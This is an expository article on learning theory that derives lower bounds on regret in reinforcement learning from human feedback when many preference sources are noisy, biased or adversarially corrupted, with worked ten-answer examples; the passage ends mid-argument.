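# Lower bounds for learning from noisy or biased human feedback: how much more feedback sources can help

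## Preference feedback, regret and what a lower bound says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems on judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it above all on language models, to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers usefully. The judgements cost money and contain errors, so anyone who collects them has to decide how many people should look at each pair of outputs. If ten raters judge each comparison instead of one, how much better can the learned policy be? (A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its outputs.)

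*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a theory paper without experiments, shows that how much extra raters help depends on the kind of error. Random errors partly cancel when more people judge, so ten raters can cut the loss from them by a factor of about three, the square root of ten. No algorithm can guarantee a bigger cut. Errors that push all the raters the same way don't cancel, and against those, ten raters may do no better than one. Formally, with K comparisons, M raters for each comparison, and a limit ω on how far any one rater's judgements stray in total from the true objective, no algorithm can guarantee a total loss below the order of the larger of √(K/M) and ω.

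### Learning from comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers that people wrote. Then they show raters two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the replies to fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Comparisons are popular because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

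Each comparison carries very little information. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models, in which the question was who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources, and the rater preferred that answer. The learner receives a single bit from this comparison, which doesn't show how much better the preferred answer was or why.

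RLHF is part of a broader field, preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a judge may compare whole trajectories, such as everything a robot saw and did during a run. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2023) analysed a learner that repeatedly runs two policies and gets one bit of feedback on which trajectory was better. For a model that answers a single prompt, the trajectory is just the answer. Many RLHF methods make a similar simplification by treating prompts as independent, so that no answer affects what comes next.

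This theory concerns learners that collect labels as they learn. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this online RLHF, as opposed to offline RLHF, where the learner has only a dataset collected beforehand. An online learner can use what it has learned so far to choose what to show the raters next.

### The ideal oracle and the sources

Shi and colleagues divide learning into K episodes. In each episode, the learner picks a policy based on everything it has seen and uses it to produce an output τ. A fixed reference policy, such as the model before training, independently produces an output τ0. Then M sources, such as raters, experts, reward models or AI judges, compare the two outputs. Each source returns one label, which is 1 if it prefers the learner's output and 0 if it prefers the reference output.

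To say whether a source errs, one needs something to err from. The model supplies an ideal oracle, an imagined judge whose preferences follow the true objective. Let R be the true reward, which the learner never sees. The ideal oracle prefers τ to τ0 with probability

p* = σ(R(τ) − R(τ0)),

where σ is the link function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. The learner knows σ. It must never fall as the difference grows, it must have no sudden jumps, and it must treat the two outputs symmetrically. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the learner's output has a reward of 1.4 and the reference a reward of 1.0, the difference is 0.4, e^(−0.4) is about 0.67, and p* = 1/1.67, or about 0.60. Equal rewards give 0.50, and a lead of 0.8 gives 0.69. Adding 5 to both rewards changes nothing, so comparisons can only ever reveal differences in reward.

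Even the ideal oracle, then, prefers the worse output quite often when the two are close.

Source number m has its own probability p_m of preferring the learner's output, which may differ from p*. Two assumptions tie the sources down. The first concerns independence: once the pair of outputs is on the table, each source in effect tosses its own coin. Raters who copy each other's answers would violate this. Raters who share a prejudice would not, because the assumption leaves open whether all the coins have the same bent. The other assumption is the limit on total corruption. For every source, over all K episodes,

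Σ|p_m − p*| ≤ ω,

whatever outputs the learner chooses to show. The limit applies to the sum, so a source can spend it as it likes. With K = 10,000 and ω = 100, a source might be off by 0.01 in every episode, or by 0.5 in 200 episodes and perfect in the rest.

### Regret, in an example with ten answers

The rest of the argument uses a small example. A learner has one prompt and ten candidate answers. In each of K = 10,000 episodes it picks one answer, and M raters compare it with a fixed reference answer. Unknown to the learner, one candidate is better than the reference, and the ideal oracle prefers it with probability 0.6. The other nine are exactly as good as the reference, so the oracle prefers each with probability 0.5. Shi and colleagues build the √(K/M) part of their bound on a problem with the same structure, except that the better answer's lead shrinks as K and M grow. The lead of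 0.1 here is for illustration.

Regret is the sum, over all episodes, of how far the learner's policy falls short of the best policy, with each policy measured by the probability that the ideal oracle prefers its output to the reference output. A learner that always gives the good answer has zero regret, and each episode with one of the other nine answers adds 0.1. A learner that picks at random is wrong nine times in ten and ends with a regret of about 900, while one that gives wrong answers for 500 episodes before settling on the good one ends with 50. Dividing regret by the number of episodes, K, gives the average shortfall, which is 0.005 per episode for the second learner. This average is the theory's closest measure of how good the learned policy is, and it includes the shortfall from episodes the learner spent experimenting.

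Other researchers add up shortfalls in reward instead of preference probability. Pacchiano and colleagues showed that in their setting, with the logistic link and suitably bounded rewards, the regret in preference probabilities is always between about a seventh and a half of the regret in rewards, so a learner that does well by one measure also does well by the other.

### Noise and corruption

The learner now has two kinds of rater. The first recognises the good answer but works in a hurry and clicks the wrong button in four comparisons out of ten. When two answers are equally good, she picks at random. Her label favours the good answer with probability 0.6, the same as the ideal oracle's, so her corruption is zero. All her error is noise, which averages out with more labels. Out of 100 such raters, about 60 will favour the good answer, give or take five. Out of ten, about six will, give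 or take one and a half, which is a much wider spread as a proportion of the raters.

The other rater always leans towards longer answers. Suppose the good answer is short, and one of the nine mediocre answers is long. The ideal oracle's probabilities for these two answers are 0.6 and 0.5, but this rater's are 0.45 and 0.65. A learner that relies on this rater settles on the long answer and loses 0.1 in every episode, for a regret of about 1,000 by the end. Hiring 99 more raters with the same taste only adds evidence for the wrong answer. Each of these raters is off by 0.15 in every episode, so the total corruption is 1,500 per rater.

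Noise and corruption are harder to separate in the formal accounting. Suppose a rater judges exactly like the ideal oracle but reports the opposite of her judgment in a random one out of ten comparisons. Her probability of favouring the good answer is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The good answer still wins more often than not, so averaging will still find it. But the difference of 0.02 from the oracle's 0.6 counts towards ω, and it adds up to 200 if the learner shows the good answer 10,000 times. A large ω therefore allows for misleading feedback but doesn't prove that the feedback is misleading.

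Real raters sometimes favor longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate in which an AI annotator, following a principle of preferring longer answers, reproduced 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, and 57.7% of those in PRISM. Coin tosses would reproduce about half. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) plausibly suggests that raters who are tired, or who cannot judge the content, may fall back on length. But the effect can be small. In the comparisons that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, the chosen answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940.

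It is also unclear how much of this is error. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which tries to remove the effect, acknowledges that people often prefer detailed answers for good reasons and that detailed answers tend to be long. Whether a preference for length counts as corruption depends on the ideal oracle's preferences, which the mathematics takes as given. Genuine differences in what raters want are a separate difficulty.

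### Lower bounds and matching bounds

A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm has at least a stated regret on some problem of a given class. Here the class contains every problem in which the sources respect the limit ω. Shi and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, including those that make random choices, this class contains a problem on which its expected regret is at least of the order of the larger of √(K/M) and ω. (No episode can cost more than 1, so regret never exceeds K, and the bound stops there too.)

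The order of the quantifiers matters. One first fixes the algorithm and then looks for a problem that is hard for it, so different algorithms may fail on different problems. No lower bound can hold for every algorithm on every problem, because a learner that always gives answer three has zero regret when answer three is the good one. The theorem does imply that nobody can design an algorithm with guaranteed regret below that order without knowing more about the problem than that it belongs to the class.

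The lower bound describes the worst case, so it allows for many easy problems and is no evidence that a typical RLHF project is as hard as the worst case. If the good answer beat the reference 95% of the time, a sensible learner with honest raters would identify it within a few hundred episodes, and the learner's regret would hardly grow afterwards. Raters' biases may also point in opposite directions and largely cancel. A developer who knows that the raters overrate length can correct for it, which reduces the task to a smaller class of problems where the bound may no longer apply.

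A lower bound alone also doesn't show that ten raters will deliver the threefold gain, because there may be no algorithm that comes close to it. Showing that requires an upper bound, which is a proof that a particular algorithm's regret never exceeds a certain level, at least with high probability. When the lower and upper bounds grow at the same rate, they match, and no algorithm can improve the rate across the whole class. Shi and colleagues have an algorithm whose regret is at most of the order of √(K/M) + ω when the learner already knows how its actions affect its surroundings, as it trivially does when it picks one of ten answers. A sum of two positive numbers is never more than twice the larger one, so the bounds match in K, M and ω, leaving aside factors for the size of the problem.

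The phrase "of the order of" has a precise meaning and a standard shorthand. O(√K) means at most some constant times √K, Ω(√K) means at least some constant times √K, and Θ(√K) means both, where the constants don't depend on K. A tilde, as in Õ or Ω̃, means that the statement also ignores logarithmic factors. These are small next to √K when K is enormous, but for K = 10,000 the natural logarithm is about 9.2, which is more than the entire gain from ten raters. A developer can use these statements to see how regret changes as K or M grows, but not to predict what the regret will be.

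The ten-answer example shows that the point at which more raters stop helping depends on the number of answers. With K = 10,000, the noise term √(K/M) is 100 for one rater and about 32 for ten. If ω is 20, the larger of the two terms falls until there are 25 raters, then stays at 20. But √(K/M) leaves out the number of answers, d. Shi and colleagues have √(dK/M), which for d = 10 is 316 for one rater and 100 for ten. Ten raters still reduce the noise term by a factor of 3.2, but the point at which more raters stop helping moves from 25 to 250.

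## Why more sources cut regret by at most the square root of their number

Shi and colleagues prove the √(dK/M) part of their bound on a problem where every source judges exactly like the ideal oracle, so ω is zero and noise is the only obstacle. The problem generalizes the ten-answer example. One of d answers beats the reference with probability 1/2 + Δ, the others win half the time, and each episode spent on one of the others adds Δ to the regret.

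The problem's difficulty depends on Δ, the good answer's lead. When the lead is large, each mistake adds a lot of regret, but the learner soon identifies the good answer. When it is tiny, the learner may never identify the good answer, but its mistakes add almost no regret. The worst case lies in between, and finding it requires a measure of how much a label helps the learner tell the answers apart.

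### How much one label is worth

Suppose a rater has just compared answer three with the reference. Either answer three is mediocre and the label was a fair coin toss, or answer three is the good one and the coin was slightly loaded. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how quickly data separate two explanations like these. For each possible label, one takes the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two explanations, then averages over the labels as they would occur under the first explanation:

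KL = ½ ln(½ / (½ + Δ)) + ½ ln(½ / (½ − Δ)) = −½ ln(1 − 4Δ²).

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It is zero when both explanations predict the same labels, and it adds up over independent labels. For a lead of 0.1 it is 0.0204 nats. Shi and colleagues use a simpler ceiling, 4Δ², which holds for leads up to 1/4 and gives 0.04 here. Either way, halving the lead cuts the information to about a quarter. At a lead of 0.01, a label carries about 0.0002 nats, so the learner needs about 5,000 labels to collect one nat.

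Pinsker's inequality turns this information into a limit on what the learner can do. If the KL divergence between two explanations is D, the probability of any event differs between them by at most √(D/2). The event can be anything the data influence, such as "the learner shows answer three in episode 700". For one label and a lead of 0.1, the limit is √(0.0204/2), or about 0.10, which matches the difference between the good answer's 60% win rate and a mediocre answer's 50%. Ten labels carry 0.204 nats, which raises the limit to 0.32. Ten times the information therefore raises the limit only by a factor of √10, which is why the final bound contains a square root.

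### The proof

Now suppose all d answers are equally mediocre and the learner runs for K episodes. It shows one answer per episode, so it shows each answer K/d times on average.

Next, suppose that answer i is good. The label probabilities then change only in episodes where the learner shows answer i. Each of these episodes has M labels, which together contribute at most 4MΔ² nats of information. The total information about answer i is therefore at most 4MΔ² times the expected number of episodes that show it, and the average over all d answers is at most 4MΔ²K/d.

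In the world of equal answers, the learner has no clue to follow, so on average over the d candidates its chance of showing any particular one in a given episode is 1/d. By Pinsker's inequality, making one of the answers good raises that average chance by at most √(½ · 4MΔ²K/d), which simplifies to Δ√(2MK/d). (This credits the learner with the labels from all K episodes, even those it hasn't seen yet, so the limit is generous.) In each episode, then, the learner shows a wrong answer with an average probability of at least 1 − 1/d − Δ√(2MK/d). Every wrong answer costs Δ, and there are K episodes, so

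regret ≥ ΔK(1 − 1/d − Δ√(2MK/d)).

This is an average over the d possible positions of the good answer, so the expected regret is at least that high for at least one position. The argument holds however the learner chooses its answers, including at random.

It remains to choose the lead. With Δ of the order of √(d/(MK)), the bracket is a positive constant, and the regret is of the order of √(dK/M). For ten answers, the best choice of Δ gives about 0.143·√(dK/M). Over 10,000 episodes this comes to:

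| Raters per comparison (M) | Hardest lead (Δ) | Floor on regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 45 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 23 |
| 16 | 0.0025 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 4.5 |

With one rater, the hardest case for the learner is a lead of one percentage point, where the good answer beats the reference 51% of the time. The learner then shows a wrong answer in at least 45% of episodes. With four raters, the hardest lead is half as large. The learner still errs in at least 45% of episodes, but each error adds half as much regret. In the worst case, then, extra raters reduce regret only by making each unavoidable mistake smaller.

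### What the floor leaves open

These numbers are lower bounds, and an actual algorithm's regret may be many times higher. The constant also depends on how tight the proof's estimates are. Replacing the upper bound of 4Δ² on the divergence with the exact value, which is close to 2Δ² for small leads, raises the lower bound for one rater from 45 to 64. The dependence on M stays the same.

The inequality gives no useful lower bound on easy problems. With one rater, 10,000 episodes and the original lead of 0.1, the bracket is about 0.9 − 4.5, which is negative. A lead of 0.1 is the hardest case only in a project of about 100 episodes.

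On a particular problem, extra raters can also cut regret by much more than the square root of their number. Suppose the learner collects 800 labels on each of the ten answers, then settles on the answer that won most often. If the best answer leads the others by 0.1, the learner almost always picks it. With one rater, the learner spends 7,200 episodes testing the other nine answers, for a regret of 720. With ten raters, it needs only 80 episodes per answer, and the regret falls to 72. Regret falls tenfold here only because the lead stayed the same. The √M limit applies to the regret that an algorithm can guarantee across all leads, including those too small for ten raters to detect.

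The proof covers only problems like this one, where the learner makes a single choice per episode. For episodes of H steps, Shi and colleagues state a bound of the order of √(dHK/M), but for the factor √H they refer to standard constructions instead of working through a proof. (The cost of learning how actions affect the surroundings, which can arise in longer episodes, is a separate matter.)

### Counting labels instead of raters

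Dividing the bound by K gives an average regret per episode of order √(d/(KM)), which depends on K and M only through their product, the total number of labels. Four raters over 10,000 episodes and one rater over 40,000 episodes both produce 40,000 labels, so the floor on average regret is about 0.0023 in both cases.

Any algorithm that uses M raters for K episodes can be imitated with one rater over MK episodes by showing each chosen answer M times in a row. The imitation collects the same labels but makes each mistake M times, so its regret is M times as large. If the original could guarantee regret below the order of √(dK/M), the imitation would have regret below the order of √(dMK), which is impossible with one rater.

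The same argument shows that M labels at once never give lower average regret than M labels in sequence. A learner with one rater can switch to another answer after every label, while a learner with ten raters has to wait for all ten. For a single source, an algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues attains the √K growth in regret, up to logarithmic factors, when the learner knows how its actions affect its surroundings.

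Only the total number of labels matters here because the project has one prompt and ten answers, so labeling a comparison a second time is as useful as labeling a new comparison of the same two answers. With thousands of prompts, the choice between repeated labels and new comparisons is more complicated. Counting labels this way also assumes that raters err independently, since ten raters who tend to make the same mistakes provide less information than ten independent raters.

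### Asking for rankings

A developer could also try to get more information from each rater by asking them to rank five or ten answers instead of choosing between two. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) analysed how much this helps in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*.

They use the Plackett-Luce model, in which the judge first picks a favourite, with each option's chance of being picked proportional to e raised to its reward. The judge then picks from the remaining options in the same way until all are ranked. As *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) points out, with two options this is the Bradley-Terry model. By Lee and colleagues' tabulation, earlier guarantees for learning from rankings didn't improve as the rankings got longer, and some got worse in proportion to the square or cube of the length, even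 though one would expect longer rankings to teach the learner more.

Lee and colleagues' algorithm, M-AUPO, selects the set of options with the highest average uncertainty, asks for a ranking, and updates its estimate of the reward. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the answer, so d now counts features instead of answers. If the rater ranks s options in each of K rounds, the final policy's reward falls short of the best possible by at most the order of d/√(sK), once K is large enough for a further term to be negligible. Their lower bound on this shortfall is of the order of d/(s√K).

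The two bounds depend differently on s. Going from pairs to rankings of ten divides the upper bound by √5, about 2.2, and the lower bound by 5. The abstract calls the lower bound "near-matching", which is fair. The later remark that it matches the upper bound when every set has the maximum size is wrong, because the two still differ by a factor of √s, about 3.2 for ten options.

The upper bound is probably closer to the truth. A ranking of s options consists of s − 1 successive choices. When the options are nearly equal, as they are in hard problems, none of these choices can carry more information than the most informative pairwise comparison, up to a constant. The ranking should therefore be worth at most about s − 1 labels, whereas the lower bound allows on the order of s². This suggests someone could raise the lower bound to d/√(sK), though Lee and colleagues don't do so. If the upper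 bound has the right rate, a ranking of ten is worth about five pairwise labels, and it is worthwhile only if a rater can produce it in less time than five comparisons take.

In Lee and colleagues' simulations, with 100 possible answers and five features, the shortfall shrank as the rankings grew from two options to ten. It also shrank with longer rankings, up to seven options, on prompts and answers from two real datasets. But a reward model supplied the "true" rewards behind those rankings, so the experiments can't show whether people rank seven answers as reliably as they compare two.

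Showing raters more options helps much less if they report only their favourite. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) studies how to find an option within ε of the best among n. When raters report only the winner, the learner needs on the order of n/ε² queries, whether each query shows two options or all n. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) likewise finds that learning to rank all the options from winners alone is no faster with larger sets than with pairs.

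The penalty can be larger under a stricter standard. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) requires the learner to order any two options correctly if their utilities differ by at least ε. With full rankings this takes of the order of V/ε² queries, where V is a limit on the variance of the noise in the judge's utilities. With winners only, it takes of the order of V/(P_min ε²), where P_min is the chance that the weakest option wins. The paper proves matching upper and lower bounds in both cases, up to logarithmic factors. Among ten options the weakest wins at most a tenth of the time, so winner-only feedback needs at least about ten times as many queries, and about a hundred times as many if the weakest option wins once in a hundred. Most of those extra queries go to sorting options that hardly ever win. A developer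 who only wants the model to give the best answer has little use for that sorting, so the milder results from 2018 are more relevant to training a model.

### The price of random flips

So far the raters have been perfect. Now let each of them misreport judgments at random, like the earlier rater who reversed one in ten, but with any probability η below one half. A label then favours the good answer with probability

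(1 − η)(1/2 + Δ) + η(1/2 − Δ) = 1/2 + (1 − 2η)Δ.

Label flips shrink the lead in the labels by a factor of 1 − 2η. A mistake still adds Δ to the regret, because the ideal oracle's preferences define regret. Information scales with the square of the lead, so a label that may have been flipped carries about (1 − 2η)² as much information as a clean one. The proof is unchanged except that M(1 − 2η)² replaces M.

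A clean label is worth about 1.6 noisy labels at a flip rate of 0.1, four at 0.25, and 25 at 0.4. At a flip rate of 0.25, the regret floor for a single rater doubles from 45 to 91. Careful raters are therefore worth much more than their error rates suggest. One who flips a tenth of the labels replaces about two and a half who flip a quarter.

A cleverer learner cannot get around this. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) contains a general theorem on how much KL divergence remains after a noisy channel with a binary input. When labels are flipped symmetrically at rate η, at most a fraction (1 − 2η)² remains, whichever two explanations the learner is trying to tell apart and whatever it does with the labels afterwards. In the example with a lead of 0.1, flips at a rate of 0.25 reduce the information in a label from 0.0204 to 0.0050 nats, just under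 a quarter of the original amount.

Such flips count towards ω even though they don't change the ranking of the answers, so ω can greatly overstate the harm they do. With a lead of 0.1 and a flip rate of 0.25, they can bring ω to 500 over 10,000 episodes. The learner can still follow the same plan as before, using four times as many labels, 3,200 for each answer. Its regret is then about 290 with ten raters and about 29 with 100, whereas based on ω alone, the expected regret would be in the hundreds for any number of raters.

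## Why no number of sources removes the cost of corrupted feedback

Random flips reduce the better answer's share of the labels, but it still gets more than half on average, so enough raters will identify it. Corruption can reduce that share to exactly half, and then labels from extra raters give no information about which answer is better. Shi and colleagues use this to prove that regret of order ω is unavoidable with any number of sources. Their proof is much shorter than the one for noisy feedback.

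### Two worlds with the same labels

The problem has two answers and a fixed reference answer. In world 1, the ideal oracle prefers answer 1 to the reference with probability 1/2 + Δ, and answer 2 with probability 1/2. In world 2, these probabilities are swapped. In both worlds, every source's feedback in every episode is a fair coin toss, whichever answer the learner shows. The lead Δ is the smaller of ω/K and 1/4.

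These sources stay within the limit ω on total corruption. When the learner shows the mediocre answer, the ideal oracle would also toss a fair coin, so the episode adds no corruption. When the learner shows the good answer, each source is off by Δ. Each source's total corruption over K episodes is therefore at most KΔ ≤ ω, whatever the learner shows.

The learner receives the same kind of labels in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Suppose it shows answer 1 in 7,000 of 10,000 episodes on average. In world 1 it makes 3,000 mistakes, and in world 2 it makes 7,000. The two numbers always add up to K, so in at least one of the worlds the learner makes K/2 mistakes or more. Each mistake costs ω/K, and therefore

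regret ≥ (K/2) · (ω/K) = ω/2.

With K = 10,000 and ω = 20, the good answer beats the reference 50.2% of the time, and the lower bound on regret is 10, whether there are a hundred raters or a million. Measured as in the noise proof, each label here carries zero nats of information about which world is real, so M raters together also provide none.

The formula ω/2 holds for ω up to K/4, which is 2,500 in the example. For larger ω, the lead stays at 1/4 and the floor stays at K/8, or 1,250.

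A developer who inspected the labels would find nothing odd, because the raters split evenly between the two answers, as honest raters do when both are equally good. Comparing the raters with each other doesn't help either, since they disagree exactly as often as independent coin flips would differ. The developer would need outside information, such as a judge known to be reliable, and the theorem doesn't cover learners that have one.

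The proof relies on all the sources making the same mistake. Because ω limits only the size of each source's errors and not their direction, a guarantee of low regret for every set of sources within the limit has to cover that case.

### Where corruption takes over from noise

An algorithm with a guarantee for the whole class has to cope both with the noise problem and with the two worlds, so its guaranteed regret cannot be below the larger of the two floors. Ignoring constants and the number of answers, the floors are equal when

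ω ≈ √(K/M), or equivalently M ≈ K/ω².

The crossover also follows from comparing the sizes of two leads. In the two worlds, corruption hides a lead of ω/K. Honest raters supply KM labels, each carrying information proportional to the square of the lead, so they would miss any lead much below 1/√(KM). These two leads are equal at the crossover. With fewer raters, corruption hides only a lead that honest raters would have missed anyway.

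In the example, the hidden lead is 0.002. An honest label would carry about 0.000008 nats at that lead, so one honest rater would supply 0.08 nats in 10,000 episodes, and the developer could do hardly better than guess. Supplying one nat would take 12 or 13 honest raters. With about that many raters or more, the developer is worse off if they are corrupted than if they are honest.

For the example, the formula M ≈ K/ω² gives the 25 raters mentioned earlier. The constants from the proofs give about 20, because the noise floor for ten answers, about 45/√M, equals the corruption floor of 10 when M is about 20.

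Neither number is very reliable. The corruption floor of 10 comes from a problem with two answers. If the sources toss fair coins on all ten answers of the running example, the learner is wrong in nine episodes out of ten on average instead of one in two, and the floor rises to 18. The two floors then meet at about six raters. But the sharper estimate of the KL divergence raises the noise floor from 45/√M to 64/√M, which moves the meeting point from 20 raters to 41 if the corruption floor is 10, or from six to about 13 if it is 18. The number of raters depends on the square of the ratio between the floors, so an error of a factor of two in either floor changes it by a factor of four. Both floors are also only lower bounds, and the regret of a real algorithm has its own constants.

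The crossover is more useful for seeing how the number of worthwhile raters changes with the project. Halving ω makes four times as many raters worthwhile. Doubling K while ω stays fixed makes twice as many worthwhile, because the same total corruption is spread more thinly. However, ω may not stay fixed as the project grows.

### Passing errors and standing biases

Shi and colleagues require each source's total error to stay within ω for every sequence of comparisons a learner might choose, including one that shows the same pair of outputs in all K episodes. If a rater's probability for that pair is always off by ε, her total error on that sequence is εK. Her ω must therefore be at least εK, even if a sensible learner would rarely show her that pair.

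This makes ω very large for ordinary biases. Over 10,000 episodes, a constant bias of one percentage point on a single pair gives an ω of 100. For the rater who likes long answers and is always off by 15 points, ω is 1,500. The floor on total regret also grows with the number of episodes, K. For ε up to 1/4 it is εK/2, so the average regret per episode is at least ε/2 however long the learner continues. As Shi and colleagues note, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret shrinks to zero unless ω grows more slowly than K.

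The two-world proof gives no reason to think that stable biases are easier to deal with than erratic ones, because its raters are stable. They always consider the two answers equally good, which is slightly wrong. Even if the learner knows that the raters never change their minds, it can't tell which answer they underrate.

Putting ω = εK into the crossover formula gives

KM ≈ 1/ε².

Whether a standing bias outweighs noise depends on the size of the bias and the total number of labels, however the developer divides them between episodes and raters. A bias of one percentage point overtakes noise after about 10,000 labels, and a bias of five points after about 400. Beyond that point, adding raters or episodes won't lower the guaranteed average regret by much. With ten answers and the constants above, the label counts are different but still scale with 1/ε².

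A small ω can describe a bias that is tiny everywhere or larger errors that are temporary. Suppose a rater mixes up the two buttons for a while. When the good answer has a win rate of 0.6, her mistake changes it to 0.4, a shift of 0.2. After 100 such comparisons the shifts add up to 20, so if her ω is 20, she must be accurate from then on. Brief fatigue or a quickly corrected misunderstanding would fit this description, but a lasting taste for long answers probably would not.

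Shi and colleagues describe the sources ambiguously. They write that each source judges outputs by a perturbed reward function R^m, which has no episode index. If that function is fixed, the limit on every sequence caps the source's error at ω/K on any comparison the learner can repeat. With ω = 20 and K = 10,000, no source could then be off by more than 0.002 on such a comparison. But they also say the errors may depend on the history, which requires the reward function to change over time, and the rater with the mixed-up buttons is possible only if it does.

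Research on misspecified bandits offers a comparison. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks an option and observes a noisy reward for that option only. In a linear bandit, the learner assumes that each option's reward is a weighted sum of its d known features. The model is misspecified if the true rewards differ from such a sum by up to ε. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) treat this as a special case of corruption in which the total corruption, C, is εK and is spread fairly evenly over the K rounds.

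Their algorithm, applied to this case, has regret of at most the order of d√K + dεK. They report that Lattimore and Szepesvári had already obtained √(dK log N) + ε√d·K for N options in 2019, with a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors. Both results contain a term that is linear in K, so a standing error causes a permanent loss here too. The loss per round can be much larger than ε, because the learner infers the value of some options from its observations of others and the errors build up. An even error adds √d·ε to the regret per round, while the general guarantee against corruption allows for dε, which is ten times as much with 100 features.

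### Who pays for corruption that nobody sees

The general lower bound for corruption has two versions. He et al. credit Gupta et al. (2019) with showing that regret must grow linearly with C, and Bogunovic et al. (2021) with a bound of Ω(dC) for linear bandits. They differ by a factor of d largely because the two lines of work count corruption differently.

In the older model, an adversary decides how to distort every option before the learner picks one. The total C is the sum of the largest distortion in each round, whether or not the learner picks that option. Hiding a lead of Δ therefore uses up Δ of this total in every round, so the adversary can do it for only C/Δ rounds. A learner that picks wrong options throughout those rounds loses about C.

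In the newer model, the adversary sees the learner's choice first, and only distortion of that option counts toward its total, C. It uses none of C while the learner tries the wrong options. A learner that divides its time evenly among d options tries the good one only once every d rounds, so C lasts about d times as long and the learner loses about dC.

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) adapts the second argument to preferences. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options per round and sees which one wins. Here, an adversary sees the options and the winner, and may then flip the result the learner sees, up to C times in total.

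The proof uses d answers. One has a reward of 1/4 and the others have a reward of zero, so the good answer wins three quarters of its comparisons. Whenever the good answer appears, the adversary replaces the label with a random one, stopping after C such comparisons. With d = 10 and C = 100, the learner has chosen 500 answers after 250 rounds, two per round. At most five answers can have appeared at least 100 times, so at least five have appeared less often. If the good answer is one of those five, the labels have not helped the learner identify it, and more than 400 of the learner's choices were answers that are each 1/4 worse, for a regret of over 100. With more answers, the adversary's 100 replacements would last proportionally longer.

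The adversary in this proof flips more comparisons than it needs to. It can reduce a win rate of three quarters to one half by flipping one win in three, or one comparison in four. In general, hiding a lead of Δ takes Δ flips per comparison on average. A shift of Δ in a source's probability also adds Δ to ω, so C and ω measure corruption on the same scale.

Shi and colleagues count errors only on the comparison that the learner actually makes, as in the newer model. If sources can change over time, the factor d should therefore apply to them too, and the argument is short. Let all the sources toss fair coins on the good answer until each has used up ω, and judge accurately afterwards. With a lead of Δ, this takes ω/Δ showings of the good answer. Until then every label is a fair coin toss, so the learner can do no better than go through the answers in some order, showing each one ω/Δ times.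 If the good answer is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, the learner gets through (d − 1)/2 wrong answers first, on average. Each wrong answer costs Δ · ω/Δ = ω, for a total of

regret ≥ (d − 1)ω/2.

For ten answers and ω = 20, the floor is 90, compared with 18 when the sources' opinions never change. The learner needs enough episodes to get through all the answers, which for K = 10,000 means a lead of at least 0.02. Shi and colleagues prove only the floor of order ω. Their known algorithm has a term of order dω, so the extra factor affects how close the floor is to that term.

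It also lowers the crossover, which rose from 25 raters to 250 when the number of answers was in the noise term alone. With the number of answers in both terms, as √(dK/M) and dω, the crossover is M ≈ K/(dω²), or 2.5 raters. With the constants included, the corruption floor of 90 is above the noise floor of 45 even for a single rater. So if sources can choose when to err, extra raters may offer almost no guaranteed gain in the running example.

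### Regret measured in rewards

Di and colleagues state their full lower bound as Ω((d√T + dC)/κ), where T is the number of rounds and κ is the smallest slope of the link function over the reward differences that can occur. The factor 1/κ appears because they measure regret in rewards instead of preference probabilities. Multiplying every reward by ten and making the link function ten times flatter leaves the labels unchanged but makes the regret from each mistake ten times as large.

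With the Bradley-Terry model and rewards between −B and B, κ is 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)). This is about a tenth for B = 1 and about 1/400 for B = 3, so the factor could matter more than everything else in the bound. However, the link function in the proof has slope κ everywhere, whereas the Bradley-Terry curve is steep near ties, and a learner that is doing well mostly compares good answers that are nearly tied.

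Di and colleagues use this in a second algorithm, which removes 1/κ from the part of the regret that grows with √T but not from the part that depends on C. They argue that an adversary who can watch the learner may save its flips for comparisons on the flat part of the curve, where each flip does the most harm. This explanation is plausible, but their lower bound doesn't prove that the 1/κ factor is necessary for Bradley-Terry raters.

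### When nobody knows how much corruption there is

All these lower bounds hold even when the learner knows the limit on corruption. Developers usually don't know it, which makes the problem harder. He et al. prove that any algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean feedback can suffer regret proportional to K once C reaches the order of √K.

Two worlds again show why. In world A, answer 1 beats the reference 60% of the time, answer 2 beats it 50% of the time, and the raters are honest. World B is the same, except that answer 2 is the best, with a win rate of 70%. The raters in world B underrate it and report a win rate of 50%, so the labels look identical in both worlds.

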